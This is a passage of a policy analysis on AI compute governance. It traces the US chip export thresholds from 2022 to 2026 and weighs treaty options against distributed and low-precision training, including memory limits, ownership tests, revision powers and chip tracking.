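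The broadest objection comes from a critic named Mueller, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, who says AI compute is "just distributed computing". In his view, governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. This objection would be decisive if overseers had to watch every computer, but they can start with accelerators because so few factories make them. The pooled gaming cards in step five show that this approach doesn't cover everything.

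Kryś and colleagues think the amount of computing power still matters, because low-communication training changes how people can combine chips without reducing the number a model needs. They expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any useful technique themselves and can afford the fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. They also expect export controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

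In every simulator estimate, training on small clusters requires more chips than training at a single site. How much this helps an overseer depends on the limit. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 4,800 H100s by Parshall's figures and 75,000 by Rahman's, and it is hard for a private buyer to purchase that many unnoticed. Rahman's figure falls to about 540 chips at 10^25 operations and to 32 at 10^24, which is too few for export controls or purchase records to catch reliably.

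## How the US chip export thresholds were revised, 2022 to 2026

The United States limits which AI chips exporters may sell to China, and it has changed that limit repeatedly as companies found ways to work within it. Chip designers have weakened the limit by making products that score just below it, and software developers have done so by getting more work out of every chip, restricted or not. Regulators can restrict redesigned chips by adopting a better metric, but this does little to offset improvements in software.

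| Date | What the government measured | Chip that fitted | How it fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic speed and link speed; a chip had to reach both limits to need a licence | H800 | Slower links, same arithmetic speed |
| October 2023 | TPP, and TPP per square millimetre of chip | H20 | About 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but more and faster memory |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory sold separately | H20 | The rule left out memory already mounted on a chip |
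| April 2025 | No new metric; the government stopped H20 sales | None | The government reversed the halt after three months |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200 | The government chose limits that admit it |
| November 2026 | Total TPP that data centres provide to Chinese companies | Any chip, up to a total of about 758 H100s | Renting, not buying |

### October 2022: arithmetic speed and links

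The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, stated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, nuclear weapons development and surveillance. A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for arithmetic speed multiplied by bit length, which is essentially today's TPP. The second was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of data transfer to and from other chips, in both directions combined, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. The bureau reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial.

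Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, a designer could avoid it by staying below one. NVIDIA's H800 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, which is more than three times the limit, but its links carry 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900. Chinese companies could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank).

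The 2022 rule also had a lower tier. According to Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, it covered chips that reached either 8 trillion operations per second or link speeds of 150 GB/s. Exporters could usually sell these chips to China without a licence unless they were for use in a "supercomputer". KPMG (2022) reports that the rule defined this as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. The government later used this tier to restrict the H20.

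### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the model from step two, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. V3's mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but creates heavy traffic, since each token's data must travel to whichever chips hold its chosen experts and back again, in nearly every layer. Slow links hurt this design more than most, and DeepSeek described several remedies in its December 2024 report on the model:

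- It limited the experts for each token to at most four servers. Data crossed the network once per server and then moved between chips inside it.
- It reserved 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip for managing traffic, which gave up about 15% of them.
- It ran two pipelines through the model in opposite directions, so that chips could compute one batch while data for another was travelling.

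The run shows that a limit on link speed alone did not stop a company from training a strong model. It provides little evidence about the effect of a limit on arithmetic speed, because the H800 was as fast as the H100 in the number formats that V3 used.

Most of the saving in computation also had nothing to do with the restriction. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a twelfth of the 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B, and DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most tests. Nearly all of the difference comes from using 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion, which would have saved just as much on H100s. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would also have helped on either chip, and only the methods for handling traffic between chips were a response to the export rule.

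DeepSeek's figure for computing time covers the final training run but not the research before it, so it doesn't show how few chips a company needs to reach that point. DeepSeek's chief executive said the obstacle was the ban on advanced chips, not money. IFP cites this as evidence that Chinese companies would have moved faster with full access to those chips.

### October 2023: TPP and performance density

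The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the 2022 chip limits with simpler ones from 17 November 2023. The test for links disappeared. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which caught the H800. The bureau also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could sell several small chips that together did the work of one large one. A weaker chip fell into a new lower tier if it had

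- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

NVIDIA's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both thresholds. It uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre chip with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. Density is TPP divided by the area of the whole chip, so the unused area lowers it.

The new formula didn't count link speed or memory, and the H20 matched or exceeded the H100 on both. Both chips have links of 900 GB/s. The H20 has 96 GB of memory, against the H100's 80 GB. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which the processor reads that memory, is about 4,000 GB/s, about 20% higher than the H100's 3,350 GB/s.

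That bandwidth matters most when a model writes an answer because, as step three showed, the chip then does little arithmetic with each parameter it loads. IFP estimates that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at this, matching the difference in bandwidth. Writing answers looked like a minor use of chips in 2023. By 2025, developers were having models write huge numbers of answers to generate training data and do reinforcement learning, and the H20 was well suited to both.

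### December 2024 to July 2025: memory and the H20

In December 2024 the bureau put export controls on high-bandwidth memory, based on bandwidth per square millimetre. As IFP points out, the controls covered memory sold on its own but not memory mounted on a chip, so the H20 stayed legal to export. The plans had leaked nearly six months earlier, and the Chinese company Huawei used the time to stockpile about a year's supply. In the 2023 rule, the bureau had rejected requests for longer notice, saying a six-month delay would allow such stockpiling.

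In April 2025, IFP warned that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. It argued that the bureau could block the sales without a new metric, because the H20 fell into the lower tier of the 2022 rules and exporters could not sell it for use in a supercomputer. IFP calculated that, to comply, a cluster had to stay below about 2,700 H20s, so the buyers would have had to spread the order over nearly 500 sites. Soon afterwards, NVIDIA disclosed that the government had restricted the H20 on these grounds. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the administration let NVIDIA resume shipments three months later.

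The supercomputer definition has its own weakness, because a cluster can be legal or illegal depending on how its 32-bit speed is calculated. IFP's figure of 2,700 chips appears to come from halving the H20's 16-bit speed to get a 32-bit equivalent. By the same method, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s reach about 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit, which fits IFP's view that DeepSeek's cluster was probably illegal. But the H100 and H800 each run actual 32-bit arithmetic at only 67 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the cluster reaches 137 petaflops and is legal.

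### January 2026: two limits that admit the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters still need a licence for chips below these limits.

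The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, whose export the government had stopped nine months earlier.

Memory bandwidth was one of two tests that IFP had proposed in 2025 to tighten the controls. The bureau used it in a rule that loosened them, but the drafting closes several gaps:

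- A chip that reaches either limit loses the easier review, so a designer can't escape by giving up one property and keeping the other.
- The memory figure includes every connection between the processor and its memory chips, wherever they sit, unless the exporter already counts it as link speed. A designer can't hide bandwidth by moving memory off the package.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
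- The total TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed half of the total shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American sales and therefore no allowance.

The rule's summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, but the binding text doesn't repeat that condition. Exporters must report link speed and memory capacity, but the rule sets no limit on either.

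The thresholds have mattered less than how officials apply them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Yet three people told The Information that he had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

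### November 2026: counting rented chips

A limit on exports does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026) traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that export controls did not cover cloud computing. The bureau narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026.

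Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new test. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (about 758 H100s or 333 B200s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The count covers "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unlike the cluster definitions in step four, the description mentions no minimum link speed, so it could cover sites that train together over slow connections. It is less clear whether the test covers a customer that rents from several unrelated companies and stays below the limit at each.

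The calculation in step one can be applied to the 758 H100s that the threshold allows, assuming 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. In about seven weeks, they would perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. In 4.5 months they would reach 9 × 10^24, just short of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The rule therefore limits the largest rented runs but still allows developers to train a model of the kind that alarmed American officials in early 2025.

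The same rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older NVIDIA chips for China were necessary (ABC News, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

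### Two readings of the record

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that hardware-centred controls are futile. Their main case is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. From the published code, they conclude that Tencent did this by training in 16-bit arithmetic, splitting the model's data across accelerators and host memory, and letting the chips exchange data directly over a fast data-centre network. They also point to restricted chips that reached China through stockpiles, resellers and foreign subsidiaries.

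The case that software undermined the thresholds is weaker than the title suggests. American developers used all of these methods too, so their use doesn't show that software made up for a slower chip. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its TPP is only about 15% of the H100's, although it is ahead on memory. Tencent benefited from chip properties that the 2023 rule didn't count, so its results reflect a fault in the metric as much as a success for software. Smuggling and stockpiling are failures of enforcement and timing that would get around any metric.

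IFP draws the opposite conclusion from many of the same facts. It considers the rationale for controls sound and blames their shortcomings on gaps in the rules, slow revision and weak enforcement. IFP says people in the AI industry could see almost a year before April 2025 that chips like the H20 would matter for frontier development, and it recommended a technical team inside the government to spot such changes early. Later events support its case for better metrics but undercut its hope that foresight is enough, since the government stopped H20 exports and then reversed the decision within three months.

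As with gaming cards in step five, the disagreement depends partly on whether a threshold has to keep a rival behind or hold everyone below a fixed level. If software efficiency triples every year, as in step one, an H20 would take about 21 months to match what an H100 could do at the start. But H100 owners would gain just as much in that time, so the gap would remain. A lasting gap is enough for the January 2026 rule, which names technological superiority as its goal, but not for the draft treaty. Gupta and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger against the treaty than against export controls.

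### Lessons for a drafter

The bureau has used TPP, the product of speed and bit length, since 2022, first for single chips and later for totals, although the limits attached to it have changed. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, set yearly allowances in TPP and required notice of any shipment of 3,200,000 or more, according to JD Supra. The administration abandoned that rule in May 2025 and formally repealed most of it in November 2026, but the new rule on rented chips uses the same unit. TPP is easy to add up across different products, but it doesn't measure memory or links, where designers put the performance they had to remove elsewhere.

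NVIDIA designed the H800 and the H20 around rules that in effect limited one property and left another unrestricted. It reduced link speed in the H800, and arithmetic speed in the H20 after the rule changed to measure arithmetic. Using several metrics helps only if the rule combines them well. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so staying below either one was enough to avoid the requirement. The January 2026 rule gives the easier review only to chips below both of its limits.

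Limits that a chipmaker enforces in software are easier to undo than limits built into the hardware. NVIDIA's drivers stop gaming cards from exchanging data directly, which makes them less useful in clusters. Gupta and colleagues report that in June 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. released modified drivers that restored direct data exchange on the RTX 4090.

The first chip limits took effect in October 2022, and their replacements followed 13 months later, in November 2023. The government stopped H20 exports 17 months after that. At the same threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, the amount a fixed number of operations could accomplish grew about 3.3-fold over the first interval and 4.7-fold over the second. Any performance recovered by redesigning a chip weakens the limits further.

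The government responded fastest by using the lower tier from 2022, which it had written before NVIDIA designed the H20. That tier had low limits and a condition on use, so officials did not have to agree on a new metric before acting against a chip that stayed within every limit in the 2023 rule.

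## Rewriting the threshold

NVIDIA's H20 passed the 2023 export limits because those limits measured arithmetic and left out memory. The draft treaty's cluster threshold originally left out memory too. When MIRI published the draft on 18 November 2025, the threshold covered clusters faster than 16 H100s, so a set of 106 H20s would have stayed just below it with about 10,200 gigabytes of accelerator memory, eight times as much as 16 H100s have.

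### Counting memory as well as speed

MIRI announced a revision on 9 April 2026. The treaty now covers a cluster if either its speed or its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, so the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. The table shows how many chips of each type an owner can keep unmonitored before and after the change, calculated from the makers' specifications.

| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit alone | Their memory | Most chips under both limits | Their speed in H100-equivalents |
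|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 | 16 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 GB | 17 | 15.8 |
| H200 | 16 | 2,256 GB | 9 | 9 |
| GH200 (144 GB version) | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 GB | 10 | 6.1 |
| A100 (80 GB version) | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 | 5 |
| H20 | 106 | 10,176 GB | 13 | 1.9 |

By Rahman's estimates in step three, the limit cuts the largest model per cluster from about 240 to 91 billion parameters, requires about five times as many clusters to reach the same quality, and makes a 10^25 FLOP run roughly 50% more expensive. According to MIRI's announcement, the change nearly doubles the cost of frontier-scale runs.

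Parshall's figures show how much the effect depends on the size of the run. They assume clusters of 16 H100-equivalents with 1-gigabit connections and two years of training.

| Operations | Clusters needed without the memory limit | With the limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 15 | 1.2-fold |
| 10^26 | 131 | 298 | 2.3-fold |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 33,838 | 26-fold |

At 10^25 operations the limit hardly matters, because the cheapest network in Rahman's simulator at these connection speeds already consists of 16-chip H100 clusters, which have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory each. At 10^27, a model of 91 billion parameters is far too small for the run, so the evader has to overtrain it heavily or split a larger model among clusters. 33,838 clusters would cost $27 billion at Rahman's price of $807,000 each.

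The clause has no effect at the treaty's own prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because Rahman's cheapest way past it, two clusters of 16 H100s for $1.6 million, is already within the memory limit. The clause also adds little to a higher cluster threshold. For clusters of 128 chips with memory in the same proportion, Parshall's count at 10^27 FLOP rises only from 174 to 193. An evader who offloads, as in step three, would lose less than these figures suggest.

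Rahman calls the burden on others minimal because workstations, single H100 servers and most rendering farms stay exempt. That is true of single machines, but a university department with three eight-chip A100 servers would have to move them into a declared facility because they have 1,920 gigabytes of memory in total, even though together they are only as fast as 7.6 H100s.

The wording of a memory threshold also affects which hardware it covers. MIRI's announcement describes a limit on high-bandwidth memory, while the treaty text refers to accelerator memory. Fourteen RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards have 1,344 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory, so they are covered by the treaty text but not by the limit as announced.

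### Host memory and memory bandwidth

No single limit on combined accelerator and host memory deals well with offloading. An eight-chip H100 server with 2 terabytes of host memory has 2,640 gigabytes in total, so a combined limit of 1,280 gigabytes would cover even one ordinary server. To keep two such servers exempt, as they are now, the drafter would have to raise the limit to 5,280 gigabytes. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 330 billion parameters, more than three times what the accelerator-memory clause is meant to allow.

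Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls should also consider memory bandwidth, memory latency and the networking between chips inside a machine. A bandwidth limit works well against chips like the H20, but for the H20 itself it would add nothing to the accelerator-memory clause, which already stops an owner at 13 chips. Together, 13 H20s read their memory almost as fast as 16 H100s, which reach 53,600 gigabytes per second in total.

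Bandwidth limits don't address offloading either, because the offloaded data travel over the slower link to host memory. A drafter could limit that link's bandwidth instead, which would restrict chips such as the GH200. But step three showed that H100s can offload over ordinary links, and that a processor can run part of a model without sending its parameters across the link.

### What makes several machines one cluster

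Under the draft treaty, chips count as a cluster if they meet any one of three tests: a shared location, links above 25 gigabits per second in total, or joint workloads. Parshall points out that the link-speed test can't be enforced when chips are sold and does little to hinder evaders except with the smallest clusters. Its practical merit is that it excludes ordinary commercial servers.

A drafter could also add a test, which the treaty lacks, that counts all the chips one organisation owns or controls, wherever they are. The table applies the four tests to three cases, each with more than 16 H100s in total.

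| Test | One firm trains a model on two 16-chip clusters in different cities over broadband | INTELLECT-1: up to 14 sites with different owners | A university with three eight-chip servers in different buildings, each doing separate work over a 10 Gbit/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Links above 25 Gbit/s in total | Not covered | Covered on some days | Covered |
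| Joint workloads | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Common ownership or control | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The link-speed test gets the first and last cases wrong, because it misses the firm that trains across cities and covers the university whose servers have nothing to do with each other. The joint-workload test gets every case right, but to apply it an inspector needs evidence of what the chips were doing. MIRI acknowledges the problem. The original treaty text already prohibited distributed training, but if inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

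Ownership is easier to establish, because sales records and company accounts show it. Rahman suggests auditing the purchases of suspected organisations, much as investigators already look for split bank payments. But an ownership test covers many harmless owners. A hospital group or a university can easily have 17 accelerators spread over several departments.

The two tests work better together. Common ownership could trigger a short declaration of where the chips are and what they do, and joint workloads could trigger full monitoring. An owner whose clusters together exceed the threshold would have to keep records showing that they work separately, so inspectors would no longer have to prove that the clusters work together. The treaty already supports this approach by barring governments from breaking up or reassigning chips so that a covered cluster falls below the threshold. The ownership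 test should count control as well as legal title, because one buyer can own chips through several companies.

Neither test reaches a pool of strangers unless the joint-workload duty falls on whoever organises the run, as step five suggested.

### Halving the line to eight

Step one showed that a threshold of 8 H100-equivalents doubles a single cluster's training time and halves its memory. A network of clusters loses much less. By Rahman's figures, reaching 10^24 FLOP in two years takes 32 H100s in two clusters. With a limit of eight chips, the evader would need four or five clusters with roughly the same number of chips in total. The model would be smaller and more heavily overtrained, and the evader would have two or three more sites to run, but the hardware would cost about the same, at $1.6 to $2 million.

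The clusters would not become much harder to find, because satellites already can't find them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres only down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips from the factory would still work at much lower thresholds, because a few companies make all the advanced chips. An overseer would therefore have to enforce a threshold of 8, like one of 16, mostly through production and sales records.

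Ordinary owners would bear most of the burden. One B200 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, so four of them, half a standard server, would exceed the new threshold. About 25 high-end gaming cards, roughly as many as a small gaming café owns, would also exceed it.

For low precision, changing the threshold's unit restricts B200s as much as halving the threshold. If each chip's speed is counted in its fastest format, as step two proposed, only three B200s fit under a threshold based on 16 H100s, the same number that would fit under one of 8 H100-equivalents. The counting rule keeps owners of 16 H100s exempt, which halving the threshold would not, so a drafter should try it before lowering the number.

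### Who may change the number, and in which direction

The faster software improves, the faster a fixed hardware threshold weakens. The next table shows how quickly this happens if nobody revises the threshold.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Time until the limit permits twice as much | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption under the treaty) | 21 months | 3.4-fold |
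| 3-fold (common central estimate) | 7.6 months | 27-fold |
| 6-fold (stress test from step one) | 4.6 months | 216-fold |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 216,000-fold |

The last rate comes from the title of a December 2025 MIRI analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It concerns developers catching up to a capability that others have already reached, the same developers a fixed limit is meant to stop. Even at the threefold rate, the treaty's review conference, scheduled every three years, would come much too late.

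The treaty therefore lets the head of its technical body change the training limits, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would start with the United States and China as members, and either could veto the change. Thirty days is quick enough for every rate in the table, but a government whose companies own many small clusters could let every reduction expire.

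In the EU, the Commission can amend its 10^25 threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. A treaty could copy that default, so that a revision stays in force until the members vote it down. This would make the rules less predictable for people who buy chips, because a cluster that was legal without monitoring might need it a month later. But putting revisions into force immediately also has an advantage, because advance notice gives companies time to stockpile, as Huawei did when plans for the memory controls leaked in 2024.

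A law that lets an agency revise the threshold also needs to say which way to move it, because an instruction to keep the number "up to date" leaves that choice to the agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months while the EU's threshold has stayed the same. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading companies would have to quadruple the threshold every year. One who wants to hold capabilities at a fixed level would have to cut it to a third every year. After two years, the first would have moved a threshold of 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 and the second to 1.1 × 10^24, a 144-fold difference.

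Tests of finished models can help decide how far to cut the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), in which Al Ramiah and colleagues propose banning runs above 10^25 FLOP, recommends capability tests for recalibrating a compute threshold. It rejects them as the main trigger for a pause because they miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The draft treaty also allows for recalibration by testing, since its technical body may test models from declared runs. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP matches one that took 3 × 10^23 a year earlier, the body has evidence for a threefold cut.

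### Restricting the research itself

Article VIII of the draft treaty aims to slow the changes that make threshold revisions necessary. It restricts improvements that would sharply reduce the resources needed for training, and the design of more efficient AI chips. It also covers distributed and decentralised methods that would allow developers to build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". The technical body would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, and researchers could pursue controlled research under monitoring.

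*Article VIII* of a companion draft, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It restricts all distributed or decentralised training methods, whatever their purpose, and methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". That wording would cover SlideDP, which fine-tuned a large model on four gaming cards, and also federated learning on phones, which has nothing to do with avoiding a threshold. The treaty's narrower text covers offloading and low precision only indirectly. Training in 4 bits takes as many operations as training in 16, so a researcher could argue that lower precision doesn't reduce the resources needed, though the clause on chip design would cover the hardware that makes it fast.

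The strongest argument for these restrictions is that every other option in this section decays without them. The table above shows the size of the effect: at a 1.5-fold rate of progress a limit lasts almost three times as long as at a threefold rate. But there are several objections:

- Researchers have already published the methods. Rahman's price of $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP relies on existing techniques, so a ban would keep the price from falling without raising it.
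- The same methods have lawful uses. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to make private data usable without moving them, which could also help countries cooperate while keeping their data at home, and to counter the concentration of power in a few companies.
- Small experiments are hard to detect. Horoi and colleagues needed only small models to improve on DiLoCo's averaging, and the treaty's drafters accept that they might miss work by a few researchers on common hardware.
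- Overseers need the results. Rahman's simulator rests on published experiments, and a regulator who suppresses them would know less about how far a threshold can stretch.
- Governments may lack the legal power. The drafters' American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that would have tested it.

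The controlled class answers the fourth objection and part of the second, since work on low-communication training could continue with the technical body watching, but it does little about the third. A national regulator outside a treaty would gain even less from it, because researchers elsewhere would keep publishing.

### Triggers that count no hardware

California and New York already combine a compute test with a test of company size. Their laws place the heaviest duties on developers that train a model above 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, gives a precedent from labour law: businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue do not meet one of the coverage tests of the federal Fair Labor Standards Act. The report describes every threshold as a compromise between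 what a regulator cares about and what it can measure.

Because a developer must meet both conditions, the revenue test doesn't cover anyone who has avoided the compute test, and it exempts well-funded start-ups that have trained a huge model but haven't yet sold much. The 2022 export rule had the same structure and the same weakness. If the law applied to any AI developer that met either condition, the revenue test would cover large companies whatever precision, memory or network they used, but it would also cover those whose models are harmless.

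Spending on computing tracks the risk more closely than revenue does. A trigger at $100 million of AI hardware would cover a network of small clusters that performs 10^26 operations, since such a network costs between $240 million and $3.8 billion by the estimates in step six. It would miss a run of 10^25 operations costing $31 million and a run of 10^24 operations costing $1.6 million. Like a revenue trigger, a spending trigger suits rules for the leading companies but is almost useless for a low, permanent limit.

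Once a company has met such a trigger, the law can put duties on the whole organisation instead of each model or site. This handles distributed training well because all the company's clusters count, connected or not. It also covers the use of finished models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing regime with a compute threshold attaches its duties to training and none to inference (running a finished model). Those regimes therefore miss the one-server deployments of trillion-parameter models in step three. But duties on a company can't reach a government's secret project or a pool with no organiser.

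Capability tests set thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of its hardware. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that requires stronger security and limits on release when a model reaches a defined level of dangerous capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a relative definition, covering general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. It suggests that regulators could add separate thresholds for specific dangers, any one of which would be enough to qualify.

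A capability test gives the same result whether the developer trained in 4 bits, offloaded the optimiser or used a thousand gaming cards. But an examiner can run it only after training, and only on a model that someone hands over. It therefore works well for an open company that trains efficiently enough to fall below a compute threshold, but not for a developer that evades oversight. The relative definition also stops covering a model that is dangerous today once the frontier has moved a year ahead. *Beyond Training* sensibly proposes using compute thresholds to select models for closer attention and other rules to govern what happens after training.

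### The options against the four techniques

A regulator of frontier companies can use a compute threshold as the first filter and rely on company-wide duties and capability tests. A treaty that sets a low limit has to keep counting chips, so it needs the memory clause, the ownership declaration and a fast revision power together. It also needs step two's rule of counting each chip in its fastest format, which directly addresses low precision.

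| Option | Low precision | Memory offloading | Training over slow links | Pooled consumer cards | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory above 1,280 GB | Little effect | Open | Much dearer from 10^26 FLOP, unchanged at 10^24 | Covers large stockpiles, not pools | Owners of older or memory-rich chips |
| Host memory | Little effect | Answers it | Strengthens the memory limit | Open | Nearly every owner of an AI server |
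| Memory bandwidth | Open | Open | Open | Open | Buyers of chips like the H20 |
| Joint workloads | Open | Open | Answers it if evidence exists | Answers it if the organiser must report | Organisers of shared runs |
| Common ownership or control | Open | Open | Answers it for a single owner | Covers stockpiles, not pools | Universities and firms with scattered servers |
| Line at 8 H100-equivalents | Offsets the 4-bit speed-up | Halves speed, leaves offloading open | More sites, about the same cost | Covers smaller stockpiles, not pools | Owners of a single new server |
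| Power to revise | Follows each advance | Follows each advance | Follows each advance | Follows, but nears household hardware | Chip buyers, through uncertainty |
| Research limits | Slows new chips | Slows it under the broader draft | Slows new methods | Slows them under the broader draft | Researchers, including those with lawful aims |
| Revenue, spending or company-wide duties | Answers it for large firms | Answers it for large firms | Answers it for large firms | Open | Large firms, whatever their risk |
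| Capability tests | Answers it if examiners get the model | Same | Same | Same, through an organiser | Developers, after training |

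## Checks to add when the threshold is not enough

The joint-workload and ownership tests work only if an inspector knows which chips exist, who holds them and what they are doing. Overseers can learn this from chip registries, features built into the chips, cloud companies' records, electricity data, informants and site visits. Some of these checks are ready now and cover chips already sold, but others need hardware that chipmakers have yet to build.

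### Tracking chips from the factory

A registry lists every accelerator with its owner and location, and the owner must report each sale, move and disposal. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility, and normally refusing transfers to anyone outside the system. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, production there would stop.

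Chips already sold are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which have a known corporate owner. They think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. In step six, 32 H100s, about one in 30,000 of those missing chips, were enough to pass 10^24 FLOP. Even the 298 clusters in Parshall's estimate for 10^26 FLOP would use less than 0.5% of them.

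*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start immediately, and the method covers chips already sold if owners declare them or they appear in sales records.

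### Location checks and licences on the chip

A chip can also help confirm where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the area. Network delays can make a chip seem farther from a server than it is, but never nearer.

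The method is vulnerable because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could respond in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore treats better chip security as a likely precondition. The method can show that a chip is in the wrong country, which is what export controls need, but it is too coarse to show whether 16 chips share a building with 16 others. For a cluster threshold, it is mainly useful for confirming registry entries and finding chips that have stopped responding.

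The US Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the dispute over whether it would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that chip tracking was feasible. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s. If so, a software update could add location checks to at least some chips already sold, but only if their owners install it.

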